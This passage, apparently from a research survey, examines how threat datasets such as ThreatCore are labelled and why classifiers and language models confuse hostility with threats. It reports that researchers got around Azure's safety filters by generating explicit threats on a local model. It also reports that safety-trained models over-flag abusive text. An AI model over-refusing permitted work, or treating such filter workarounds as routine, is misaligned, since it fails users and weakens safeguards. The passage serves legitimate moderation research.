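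The descriptions of the two annotators match the university email addresses of Bruni and Bardazzi, so they were probably two of the three researchers who wrote the definition. Their agreement shows that two people who know the rules well can apply them consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rules are right or that strangers with the same guidelines would make the same decisions. Both rejected "Lock her up!" and accepted "He needs to be tortured", and a third reader could reasonably object to either decision.

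Other projects have given coders equally debatable rules. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) searched Twitter for a list of threatening expressions and had coders label some of the results as dangerous or not. The instructions excluded threats about sports but counted ambiguous one-word threats as dangerous. Hammer's coders labelled a sentence from the YouTube comments non-violent when they couldn't decide. Either rule makes coders more consistent, but an ambiguous one-word threat would get opposite labels in the two datasets.

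Even with such detailed rules, the coders in the dangerous-speech project reached a kappa of only 0.57 on a sample of tweets. They eventually labelled 3,636 of 5,011 tweets (73%) as not dangerous, although the search was designed to find direct threats. Other projects have reported similar levels of agreement about violence. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), coders separated violent from non-violent hate with an average kappa of 0.67, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 depending on the language. That average is well below 0.91 but higher than their 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, which suggests that violence is easier to recognise than the boundary between hatred and rudeness.

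Experts rechecking older labels haven't always agreed either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts reread 100 tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful for HatEval, and judged whether each was hate speech under the law. Their average agreement was 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. They had no label for threats, but one source of disagreement was whether a tweet could incite violence. Legal tests are more complicated than *ThreatCore*'s guidelines, so we should expect lower agreement. Still, if two or three outsiders relabelled a few hundred of *ThreatCore*'s texts, we would know much better how far its labels depend on the people who made them.

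### Threats written by machines

The relabelled data contained too few implicit threats to test classifiers well, so Bruni and colleagues used language models to write more. They generated the implicit threats with xAI's Grok-3, which they accessed through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure's safety filters were particularly strict about explicit threats, so they generated those on their own computers with Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba. Grok-3 produced about 4,000 implicit threats, so the filters were evidently better at blocking violent words than threatening intentions.

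Some of the implicit threats refer to real crimes, accidents and natural disasters that happened after the models' training data ended. This was meant to make models infer the threat from the wording instead of relying on memorised examples.

The same two annotators then labelled all 6,073 machine-written texts, with a kappa of 0.964. They did more than confirm what the models had been asked to write. The models had produced 2,000 supposedly explicit threats and 4,073 implicit ones, but the annotators counted 1,416 explicit threats, 4,125 implicit threats and 532 non-threats. At least 584 of the 2,000 texts meant as explicit threats, or 29%, must therefore have ended up in another class. With these texts added, the final dataset looks like this:

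| Class | From earlier datasets | Machine-written | Total | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 6,130 | 1,416 | 7,546 | 19% |
| Implicit threat | 796 | 4,125 | 4,921 | 84% |
| Non-threat | 8,765 | 532 | 9,297 | 6% |
| All texts | 15,691 | 6,073 | 21,764 | 28% |

About 84% of the implicit threats in *ThreatCore* are machine-written, nearly all of them probably by one model, while 94% of the non-threats come from earlier datasets. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic texts may differ from real ones in length, word choice and style. A classifier trained on the dataset could use such differences as a shortcut. If it labelled all machine-written text, and nothing else, as implicit threats, it would find 84% of the implicit threats with a precision of 68%. Its F1 for that class would be 0.75, about the same as the best result Bruni and colleagues got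 from any model they tested. Their models can't have learned this shortcut, because they weren't trained on the dataset.

The labels for these texts may also be less certain than the kappa suggests. An annotator who knows that a model was told to write veiled threats has a reason to read "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" as a threat. The annotators did reject 532 texts, but they probably knew that most of the batch was supposed to be threatening, and a moderator reading live comments has no such hint.

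The simplest precaution is to report results separately for the 796 implicit threats from earlier datasets. That sample is also biased, because more than half of it comes from ThreatGram101 and another 47 are artificial posts by Vidgen and others. But it is large enough to show whether a classifier that does well on Grok-3's veiled threats can also recognise those written by people.

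## Why classifiers mistake hostility for threat and miss polite threats

A classifier trained on mixed labels tends to flag hostile messages that threaten nobody and miss threats that contain no hostile words. Better labels would prevent only some of these mistakes, because threats are rare and the facts that make a message a threat are often missing from its text.

### How one label leads to two errors

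During training, a classifier gives each text a score *p* between 0 and 1. The training algorithm compares this score with the coders' label *y*, which is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and computes a penalty. The usual formula is

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is near zero when the score is close to the label, and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The algorithm keeps adjusting the classifier to lower the average penalty, so the classifier can learn any pattern that helps, including patterns the coders did not have in mind.

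When threats and insults share a single "toxic" label, a classifier is trained to score both "I am going to kill you" and "You are a fucking moron" close to 1. Telling them apart doesn't lower the training loss, so the classifier learns what toxic comments have in common, which is mostly hostile wording.

If a developer uses a toxicity score to look for threats, an insult might score 0.95 and "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" 0.05, because the second sentence resembles thousands of harmless messages about meetings. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many of those messages, and would still flag the insult.

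A separate label for threats only partly solves this problem. In Jigsaw's collection of news-site comments, up to ten annotators read each comment, and its *threat* label is the fraction who saw a threat, according to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019). If three out of ten notice a veiled threat, its label is 0.3. A classifier that predicts this label perfectly will also score it 0.3, which is below most thresholds for flagging a comment.

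### Violent and profane words as shortcuts

Some categories depend on single words. Risch and Krestel point out that one swear word is enough to put a comment in the profanity class, whatever else it says. One word isn't enough to identify a threat, since "kill" appears in both death threats and complaints about deadlines. But if nearly all the training texts containing "kill" have the same label, a classifier can learn to rely on that word alone.

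Yin and Zubiaga measured this effect for slurs and swear words by training the neural network BERT on three collections of posts. BERT tended to classify abusive posts as harmless if they contained no word from their lists of these words, and it often flagged harmless posts that contained one.

How often BERT flagged harmless swearing depended on its training data. In a 2018 collection by Founta and others, only 8% of the normal posts contained a listed word. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had gathered by searching for such words, 96% of the normal ones did, and BERT made this mistake much less often there. A classifier can learn that a word is often harmless if its training data includes enough harmless examples, so a threat detector needs plenty of sentences like "This deadline is killing me".

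van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, found the same two errors in Jigsaw's older collection of Wikipedia comments. They combined several classifiers into one system, then read 200 toxic comments it had missed and 200 comments it had wrongly flagged. Half of the missed comments contained no common hate or swear word, such as "she looks like a horse". Of the false alarms, 60% contained swear words, including one from a man who had called himself an asshole while apologising.

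These figures cover only the toxic class, because van Aken and colleagues didn't analyse errors on threats. They judged that 53% of the supposed false alarms were toxic comments that the coders had missed. Since 53% and 60% add up to more than 100%, some of the flagged comments with swear words must have been correct detections.

A classifier can learn shortcuts from parts of words. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes a classifier that marked the letters "nt" in a misspelling of "magnificent" as toxic, probably because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end with the same letters.

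### Who will do what to whom

To recognise a threat, a reader has to work out who would do the harm and who would suffer it. Labelling a text as hateful or toxic rarely requires this. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem with a test set of 3,728 short sentences in 29 groups, which contrasts hateful sentences with harmless ones in similar wording.

They tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on Founta's, along with two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. These are the percentages of correct answers on six of the tests:

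| Test | Correct answer | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat to shoot or otherwise harm members of a protected group | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Statement that "we should get rid of" a protected group | Hateful | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
| Negated statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
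| Criticism of hate speech that quotes it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of an individual, such as "I will hurt you" | Not hateful | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |

Perspective caught every direct threat but was right about only five of the 133 negated statements (third row). It flagged people who said that a group *shouldn't* die almost as reliably as people who threatened to kill its members. SiftNinja did very well on the negated statements, but only because it flagged hardly anything.

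Perspective and both versions of BERT almost always classified harmless swearing correctly, as when a man says he wants to get "the fuck out of here". This is evidence against the simplest account of shortcuts, that classifiers flag any text containing a swear word. The three models mostly misclassified text in which a "no" or quotation marks reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase.

The first two rows show why a classifier learns so little from a merged label about who will act. In the first test, the speaker says they will do the shooting, while the second is closer to a call for violence. HateCheck puts both under "threatening language", and the correct label for both is "hateful", so a classifier can get every case right without distinguishing a threat from a call for violence.

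"I will hurt you" is not hateful under Röttger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. So even a perfect hate speech classifier would miss this threat.

These results date from December 2020, when Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective using its score for identity attacks, with a threshold of 0.5, rather than its threat score. HateCheck's sentences are also easy to read, and its 133 direct threats are probably only 19 templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) considered such sentences too simple and generic, so for *GPT-HATECHECK* they had a language model write more varied ones, which exposed weaknesses that the original tests had missed. Perspective's 100% is therefore probably higher than its score on threats from real users would have been.

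#### Hateful or violence-provoking

Training a classifier on a narrower label gives it examples of the difference between hostility and threat, but the difference may still be hard to learn. For *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) asked Asian coders to label 1,000 tweets about COVID-19. Three coders judged whether each tweet was hateful and, separately, whether it could provoke violence against Asian people. Violence-provoking speech is a much wider category than threats, and includes dehumanising remarks and claims that the whole group is guilty of something.

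The best macro-F1 was 0.89 for hateful speech and 0.69 for violence-provoking speech. This gap reflects class imbalance, not just subtlety of meaning. Hateful tweets made up about a third of the data for the first task, while violence-provoking tweets made up only 11% of the data for the second (246 examples). Random guessing also got a lower macro-F1 on the second task.

The classifier could separate violence-provoking tweets from neutral ones and from tweets opposing hate, but it struggled to separate them from tweets that were hateful without provoking violence. Verma and colleagues compared these two kinds of tweet and found no significant difference in sentiment, emotional vocabulary or swearing. For example, two tweets used the same slur and mentioned killing. The hateful one denied that a man had killed some Asian people and blamed a virus instead, while the violence-provoking one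 suggested lining people up and shooting them.

Verma and colleagues suspect that BERT-like models are poor at working out how words combine to give a sentence its meaning. That fits HateCheck's results on negated statements, though Verma and colleagues' own evidence is a few misclassified examples. The two kinds of tweet are also similar partly because of how they chose the data. They took only tweets that an earlier classifier had scored at least 0.9 for provoking violence, so hateful tweets that looked clearly different from violence-provoking ones were unlikely to be included. Despite the high scores, the coders judged only 246 of those 1,000 tweets to be violence-provoking.

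#### Training on the tests

One possible remedy is to train the classifier on more sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on some of HateCheck's tests and evaluated it on others. Accuracy rose on tests the model hadn't seen if the training data contained related ones, such as another test about negation. When they held back a whole class of tests, accuracy on that class didn't improve, and macro-F1 on ordinary tweets fell.

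One of the new mistakes was on a tweet that asked for a scholarship, written with spaces between the letters. BERT gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the extra training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck uses that kind of spacing only in hateful sentences, so BERT had presumably learned to treat the spacing itself as hateful. Extra training examples need harmless counterparts with the same surface features, or the classifier replaces one shortcut with another.

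### Too few threats to learn from

Only 689 of the 223,549 Wikipedia comments that van Aken and colleagues studied, or 0.3%, are labeled as threats, compared with 21,384 labeled as toxic. A classifier that gives every comment the same score, equal to the label's share of the data, has an average training loss of about 0.32 for toxicity but only 0.02 for threats. It can therefore reduce its total loss about 15 times as much by learning about toxicity as by learning about threats. If one network handles all the labels, most of what it learns will help it predict the common ones.

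Developers can give rare examples more weight in the loss. Röttger and colleagues did so for hateful tweets, which made up 5% to 6% of their training data. But extra weight on threats also raises the scores of text that resembles them, so it tends to reduce missed threats but increase false alarms.

Although threats were rare in the Wikipedia comments, the individual classifiers that van Aken and colleagues compared did only somewhat worse on them than on average. Their F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.74 for threats, while their averages over all six labels were 0.75 to 0.78. A simple statistical model that used short sequences of letters scored higher on threats than the neural networks did. That would make sense if most of the labelled threats used the same few violent words, as Fortuna and colleagues' measurements of vocabulary suggest. If so, the scores are also weak evidence of how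 well the classifiers detect polite threats, which the coders may never have labelled.

The classifiers disagreed more about threats than about the other labels. Two of the neural networks made predictions with a correlation of 0.85 on average but 0.65 for threats, although their F1 on threats was almost the same. With so few examples, each network's design seems to have influenced what it learned.

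#### The same detector on rarer threats

Rarity also affects a classifier after training. Hammer's 2014 detector missed about 10% of threats while raising false alarms on 5% of other sentences. If those error rates stayed the same, its precision would depend entirely on how common threats were. The table applies them to 100,000 texts, using the prevalence in the YouTube threat corpus and in InViS:

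| | YouTube corpus | InViS |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.8% | 0.81% |
| Threats | 4,800 | 810 |
| Threats found | 4,320 | 729 |
| False alarms | 4,760 | 4,960 |
| Precision | 48% | 13% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. On the YouTube comments, about half of what it flags is a threat, but on the InViS posts, moderators would read roughly seven false alarms for each threat they found. To reach 50% precision there without missing more threats, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%. In practice, the error rates would also change, since people write differently on different platforms.

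Developers who want fewer false alarms usually raise the score threshold for flagging a text. As the threshold rises, the classifier first misses the threats with the lowest scores, which are likely to be the polite ones.

### What one message leaves out

"I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" is usually a harmless plan to meet. Suppose one in a thousand people who write it is a stalker. A classifier that reads only the sentence must give all thousand messages the same score, and the score that minimises the loss is 0.001. The stalker's message will therefore fall below any sensible threshold. Relabelling or extra training would not help, because 0.001 is already the best score based on the text alone. Catching the threat would require other information, such as whether the recipient had blocked the sender.

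Toxicity is also hard to detect without context. The classifier in *ToxCCIn* missed many toxic comments because it had no information from outside the text, such as whom a comment was aimed at. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) found that software developers' remarks can seem harmless in isolation but toxic in a longer discussion. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, vague outbursts and insider slang made it hard for classifiers to identify the target.

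None of these studies measured threats separately, and HateCheck can't provide that measurement because Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out anything that needed context. Missing context probably matters at least as much for implicit threats, which often depend on what has already happened between two people.

Data collection can make this worse. Verma and colleagues note that users often write "they" or "them" instead of naming a group, to avoid penalties from moderators. Their dataset has few such tweets because they collected it by searching for anti-Asian terms. A classifier trained on it would have few examples of the disguised wording it most needs to learn.

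### Two detectors, two kinds of failure

*ThreatCore*, the relabelled dataset, lets researchers measure both errors on threats themselves. In 2026, Bruni and colleagues used it to test Perspective's threat score, with a threshold of 0.7, and a classifier called ModernBERT.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, explicit threats | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Perspective, implicit threats | 0.283 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
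| Perspective, non-threats | 0.462 | 0.993 | 0.630 |
| ModernBERT, explicit threats | 0.427 | 0.402 | 0.414 |
| ModernBERT, implicit threats | 0.328 | 0.901 | 0.481 |
| ModernBERT, non-threats | 0.744 | 0.092 | 0.164 |

In *ThreatCore*, Perspective missed nearly four in five explicit threats and almost all implicit ones. It rarely classified merely hostile text as a threat, even though most of the dataset's non-threats are slogans and insults that earlier researchers had labelled as threats or grouped with threats.

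Perspective gives a single threat score that doesn't separate explicit from implicit threats, but the table has a row for each. Bruni and colleagues don't say how they divided the results. The figures are consistent with counting each flagged threat as correct for its true class and each flagged non-threat as a false alarm against both threat classes. If they used this method, Perspective flagged about 1,668 explicit threats, 26 implicit threats and 66 non-threats. These counts reproduce all the precision figures in the table, including 0.283 for implicit threats (26 out of 92).

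It is more natural to treat Perspective as a yes-or-no detector, which gives it a precision of 96% and a recall of 14%. The high precision is largely due to the dataset, where 57% of the texts are threats. At the prevalence in InViS, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%, barely above the 13% for Hammer's error rates, and Perspective would find far fewer of the threats. Its false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, though, since few of them look as threatening as *ThreatCore*'s non-threats. Bruni and colleagues tried only one threshold. A lower one would have caught more threats, but we can't tell how many of those would have been implicit.

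ModernBERT made the opposite error. Bruni and colleagues used it as a zero-shot classifier, with no labelled examples. It judged how well each text fitted the sentence "This text belongs to class…", completed with each class name in turn. We can calculate from its precision and recall that it labelled about 95% of all the texts as some kind of threat, and about 62% as implicit threats. Its recall of 0.901 for implicit threats is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

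ModernBERT labelled about 8,400 of the 9,297 non-threats as threats. It classified about 38% of all the texts correctly, while a program that always answered "non-threat" would have been right about 43% of the time. ModernBERT probably mislabelled so many non-threats because it had only the names of the classes, without *ThreatCore*'s definitions, and a hostile slogan seems closer to "implicit threat" than to "non-threat".

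Bruni and colleagues give ModernBERT a macro-F1 of 0.502, which must be a mistake, because its three F1 scores average 0.353. The averages they print for its precision and recall are correct, so the error seems confined to that one number. It makes ModernBERT look much better than Perspective, which has a macro-F1 of 0.333, when their scores are close.

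## How language models handle the distinction

A general language model can classify text without training on labelled examples. A developer writes the definition of a threat into a prompt, adds the text and asks for a label. This avoids training on mixed labels, but the model has learned from a vast amount of writing in which people use "threat" loosely. Its makers have usually trained it to treat harmful content cautiously. Either could lead it to label hostile text as a threat.

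### Six models on ThreatCore

Bruni and colleagues had six language models classify the texts in *ThreatCore* as explicit threats, implicit threats or non-threats. They tried five prompts per model, some with worked examples, and reported the scores for the best prompt, averaged over five runs. If they chose the best prompt using the same texts they scored the models on, as seems likely, all the scores are slightly too high.

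The three middle columns give precision, recall and F1, rounded to two decimal places. The last column is a calculation from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Non-threat | Explicit threat | Implicit threat | Macro-F1 | Threats labelled non-threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.86 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.721 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 / 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.683 | 5% |
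| Grok-3 | 0.72 / 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.673 | 24% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.663 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.612 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 / 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.89 / 0.52 | 0.565 | 2% |

GPT-oss 20B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, had the best macro-F1. Llama 3.3 70B caught 89% of the implicit threats but recognised only 32% of the non-threats, so it mistook most harmless or merely hostile texts for threats. Microsoft's Phi-4 recognised 86% of the non-threats but only 46% of the implicit threats.

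Macro-F1 is a poor guide here because it penalises a model for confusing the two kinds of threat as well as for mistaking an insult for a threat, and moderators care much more about the second mistake. Phi-4 labelled about 8,800 texts as non-threats with a precision of 0.904, so about 850 of them were threats, or 7% of the 12,467 threats in the dataset. It wrongly flagged 14% of the non-threats, compared with 34% for GPT-oss, which also missed slightly more threats. Phi-4 was therefore the best of the six models at separating threats from everything else, although it came fourth on macro-F1.

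Bruni and colleagues conclude that Phi-4 has difficulty with subtle threats. The figures suggest that it mainly had trouble distinguishing implicit threats from explicit ones. It failed to label about 2,700 implicit threats as implicit, but it can't have labelled more than 850 of them as harmless, so it must have labelled most of the rest as explicit.

The scores for implicit threats also depend heavily on machine-written text, which makes up 84% of that class. Grok-3 generated nearly all of this text, but when the models were tested, only Phi-4 had a lower recall on the class. Bruni and colleagues don't give separate results for the implicit threats from earlier datasets.

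Even Phi-4's false alarm rate could be far too high for a platform where threats are rare.

### Political slogans read as threats

Bruni and colleagues read through the mistakes and found that models had labelled "All the FBI should be put in prison" and "lock her up!!" as threats. They took this as a sign that the models associate hostility with threat. Models also missed an explicit threat, a post saying that non-binary people need to be shot. Its writer had repeated letters in several words, and Bruni and colleagues suspect that the models took the odd spelling for sarcasm. These are a few examples without counts, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

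Flagging the slogans as threats may not be a mistake, since *ThreatCore*'s written definition of a threat covers punishment. This could affect the scores a great deal, because about half of the non-threats are the "judicial threats" from Telegram, many of which demand that somebody be jailed. A model could be marked wrong on all of these without ever confusing an insult with a threat. GPT-oss flagged 34% of the non-threats, but that figure therefore doesn't measure how often it mistakes rudeness for a threat. Separate scores for insults and political demands would show how often it flags each.

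Safety training may explain some of the over-flagging. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several datasets, chat models trained with human feedback to be safer, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, labelled too much text as abusive, while models trained only to follow instructions labelled too little. But safety training can't be the whole explanation for the results on *ThreatCore*, because Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 both had it, yet Phi-4 wrongly flagged 14% of the non-threats and Llama 3.3 flagged 68%.

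### Naming the actor, the act and the victim

Bruni and colleagues also tried to make the models consider who would do what to whom before choosing a label. They borrowed the idea from semantic role labelling, a technique for finding the participants in the event that a sentence describes. Here is how it could work on "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday":

1. The first prompt asks a model for the actor who will cause the harm, the action that causes it and the victim. The model might answer that the actor is the writer, the action is an ambush and the victim is the reader.
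2. The second prompt contains the original sentence and these three answers, and asks for one of the three labels. Since the action is violent but the sentence contains no violent word, "implicit threat" is the natural choice.

They could test only four models this way. They had used GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose safety filters blocked the first step because the model has to write out the violent act. The results for the other four, without and then with the roles, were:

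| Model | Macro-F1 | Non-threats labelled as threats | Threats labelled as non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.663 → 0.773 | 14% → 21% | 7% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.612 → 0.703 | 52% → 43% | 11% → 7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.721 → 0.687 | 34% → 32% | 8% → 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.565 → 0.668 | 68% → 37% | 2% → 9% |

Phi-4 with roles had the highest macro-F1 of any system in the study, but it was worse at telling threats from non-threats than Phi-4 without roles, with more false alarms and more missed threats. Its macro-F1 rose because its F1 for implicit threats doubled from 0.375 to 0.749, while its F1 for non-threats fell from 0.880 to 0.812. So the roles helped Phi-4 tell implicit threats from explicit ones. Only Qwen2.5 had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed threats with roles.

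Naming the actor should help because a threat commits the speaker to doing something. In "Somebody should break his legs", the actor is "somebody", which marks the sentence as a call for violence. "You are a fucking moron" has no harmful action to name, and leaving that answer blank gives the model a good reason to choose "non-threat". This may be why Llama 3.3 flagged two-thirds of the non-threats without the roles and far fewer with them.

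A model gets no credit on *ThreatCore* for noticing that the actor isn't the speaker, however, because the annotators counted calls for violence such as "He needs to be tortured" as threats. When given roles, the models did recognise that sentence as a threat, but only as an implicit one. They also continued to classify "Arrest and remove the illegitimate bastard" as an implicit threat, which is understandable because an arrest, like an assault, has an actor, an action and a victim.

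The method could also mislead a model, because the first prompt assumes that somebody will cause harm. If the office sentence came from a friend with lunch plans, a model that had to name a harmful action might invent the ambush, and the second prompt would then present that guess as fact. Conversely, a more literal model would find no harmful action in a stalker's message and leave the answer blank, which would make the message look innocent. Three of the four models did miss more threats with the roles than without them.

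GPT-oss may have gained least because it is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. It may already have been working out who would do what, in which case the extra prompt mostly added a chance of error. All these explanations are guesses, since Bruni and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the extracted roles were. They also didn't try a second prompt that only told the model to think again, so some of the improvement may come from the extra step rather than the roles.

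### Training a language model on threats

Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, did this with Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2, in versions with about 7 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Where the original model multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *M*, the fine-tuned model computes

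*Mx* + *ABx*

and training changes only *A* and *B*. If *M* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. Nguyen and colleagues gave *A* eight columns and *B* eight rows, so for a matrix of that size the correction has only 65,536.

The researchers made six datasets by combining 915 threats with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 non-threatening texts from one of two hate speech datasets. Of the threats, 606 were the artificial posts by Vidgen and others, and 309 came from the Threatening English Language corpus, collected by Gales and two colleagues. They held back a tenth of each dataset for testing.

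The results with 10,000 non-threats from the dataset by Vidgen and others show the differences most clearly. The published scores imply these counts:

| Classifier | Threats found (of 95) | False alarms (of 997) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 19 | 5 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| BERT, with threats repeated in training | 67 | 109 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 44 | 15 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 9 | 0.84 |
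| Llama 2 7B | 82 | 6 | 0.90 |

BERT almost never predicted a threat because threats were rare in its training data. Repeating the threats until they were as common as the other texts increased the number BERT found from 14 to 67, but it then raised 109 false alarms. Llama 2 found 82 threats with six false alarms, without any repetition. A larger model seems to learn much more from a few hundred examples, though Gemma's weak result shows that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

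The test doesn't show whether these models can tell a threat from an insult. All the non-threats came from texts labelled not hateful in the original datasets. Nguyen and colleagues left out more than 21,000 posts in the dataset by Vidgen and others that were hateful but not labelled as threatening. Llama 2 could therefore have done very well by learning to recognise hostility alone. Some of the "not hateful" texts may also be threats unrelated to anyone's identity, and a classifier that caught them would be marked wrong.

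The models may also have learned to recognise where a text came from. When Nguyen and colleagues took the 10,000 non-threats from a different hate speech collection, BERT's F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and Gemma's from 0.57 to 0.83, while Llama 2's hardly changed. The threats were the same, so the non-threats must have become easier for BERT and Gemma to pick out, perhaps because people on other platforms write differently.

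### GPT-4 on an incel forum

*Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could replace human coders in labelling posts from incels.is, the forum that Chen and colleagues also used for InViS. Two people classified 3,028 posts as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.69, though the abstract gives 0.65. GPT-4's best kappa was 0.54 with one coder and 0.62 with the other.

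That level of agreement is respectable for a model with no training on the task. But Matter and colleagues improved their prompt by studying GPT-4's mistakes on the same 3,028 posts, so agreement on new posts would probably be somewhat lower.

To save money, they sent GPT-4 many posts in each request. The number of posts per request strongly affected the labels:

| Posts per request | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Average of the human coders |
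|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly violent | 28% | 26% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| Implicitly violent | 14% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 2% | 7% |

GPT-4 labelled seven times as many posts implicitly violent when given ten at a time as when given 200. The share labelled explicitly violent fell by less than half in the larger batches. The definitions were the same, so a developer who enlarged the batches to cut costs could lose most of the implicit cases without noticing. Matter and colleagues used batch size to adjust the model's sensitivity and chose 50, which came closest to the human coders' totals.

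The prompt asked GPT-4 to identify "violence / hate" as a single category, which is much broader than threats. Its example of implicit violence was "I would rather date apes than women", which is dehumanising but doesn't threaten anyone. With this prompt, GPT-4 could agree perfectly with the coders and still fail to separate threats from insults.

How broadly a study defines violent language greatly affects how many posts it classes as violent. Matter and colleagues classed 15.7% of posts as violent across the coded sample and another 30,000 posts that GPT-4 labelled. Chen and colleagues, who required a threat or use of force, found 73 violent posts (0.7%) among roughly 10,000 from the same forum. The samples may cover different periods, but a twentyfold difference must be mostly due to the definitions.

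GPT-4 did have an advantage over older classifiers in recognising the forum's coded terms. Users write "Just go ER" to suggest that someone imitate Elliot Rodger, and a classifier that had never seen the abbreviation would miss the violent meaning. Matter and colleagues report that GPT-4 was very good at recognising such terms, probably because the terms appeared in its training data. They don't give a separate score for these posts.

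### Newer models

Most of the models in these three studies were small, and all were old by late 2026. The most recent, GPT-oss, came out in August 2025. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how well a current frontier model separates threats from other hostile text, so the scores above don't show the limit of what language models can do.

The nearest substitute is *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, September 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models on 20,000 of Jigsaw's news-site comments. Recall on the threat label was 82% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for Gemini, compared with 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 50% for Qwen2.5 7B. The newer models missed fewer threats, but without precision scores we can't tell how many insults they also labelled as threats. The figures may also rest on very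 few comments, since a random sample of that size would contain only about 17 threats at the threshold Bruni and colleagues used.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues had each model judge the same text under two separate rules, one about wording (offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions) and one about intention (whether the author expresses, endorses or encourages harm). They determined the correct answers by having GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six properties. A text broke the intention rule if it scored above 3 for both harmful themes and the author's support, and if its support score exceeded its score for critical distance by more than 2. None of these scores depends on who will act, so threats, calls for violence and endorsements all count.

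GPT-5.2 got both answers right for 74% of the news-site comments that broke only one of the two rules, but for only 46% of those that broke both or neither. It flagged too many comments for their wording and too few for their intention, so it did well when only the wording was bad and poorly when neither the wording nor the intention was.

GPT-5.2 recognised 33% of the comments with a harmful intention, and Gemini recognised 25%. These low rates do not necessarily mean that the models miss threats, because the intention rule covers far more than threats. For example, at least one of the four models missed a hostile comment that argued against admitting more Somali refugees but did not threaten anyone.

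Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested still newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky, which labels threats, rudeness and intolerance separately. Its threat label also covers calls for violence. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.41 and Bluesky's own moderation service 0.22. These scores measure only how well each system separated safe posts from unsafe ones of any kind, and just 27 of the posts were unsafe.

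Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The two usually agreed, but of the posts that Gemma labelled as threats or intolerance, Gemini labelled many as merely rude and a few as safe. Most of the human annotators' disagreements also involved the labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness. Refusals were rare, at no more than 0.7% of posts for Gemini, so the kind of blocking that stopped Bruni and colleagues' experiments on Azure was not much of an obstacle here.

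## How moderation services and AI companies draw the line
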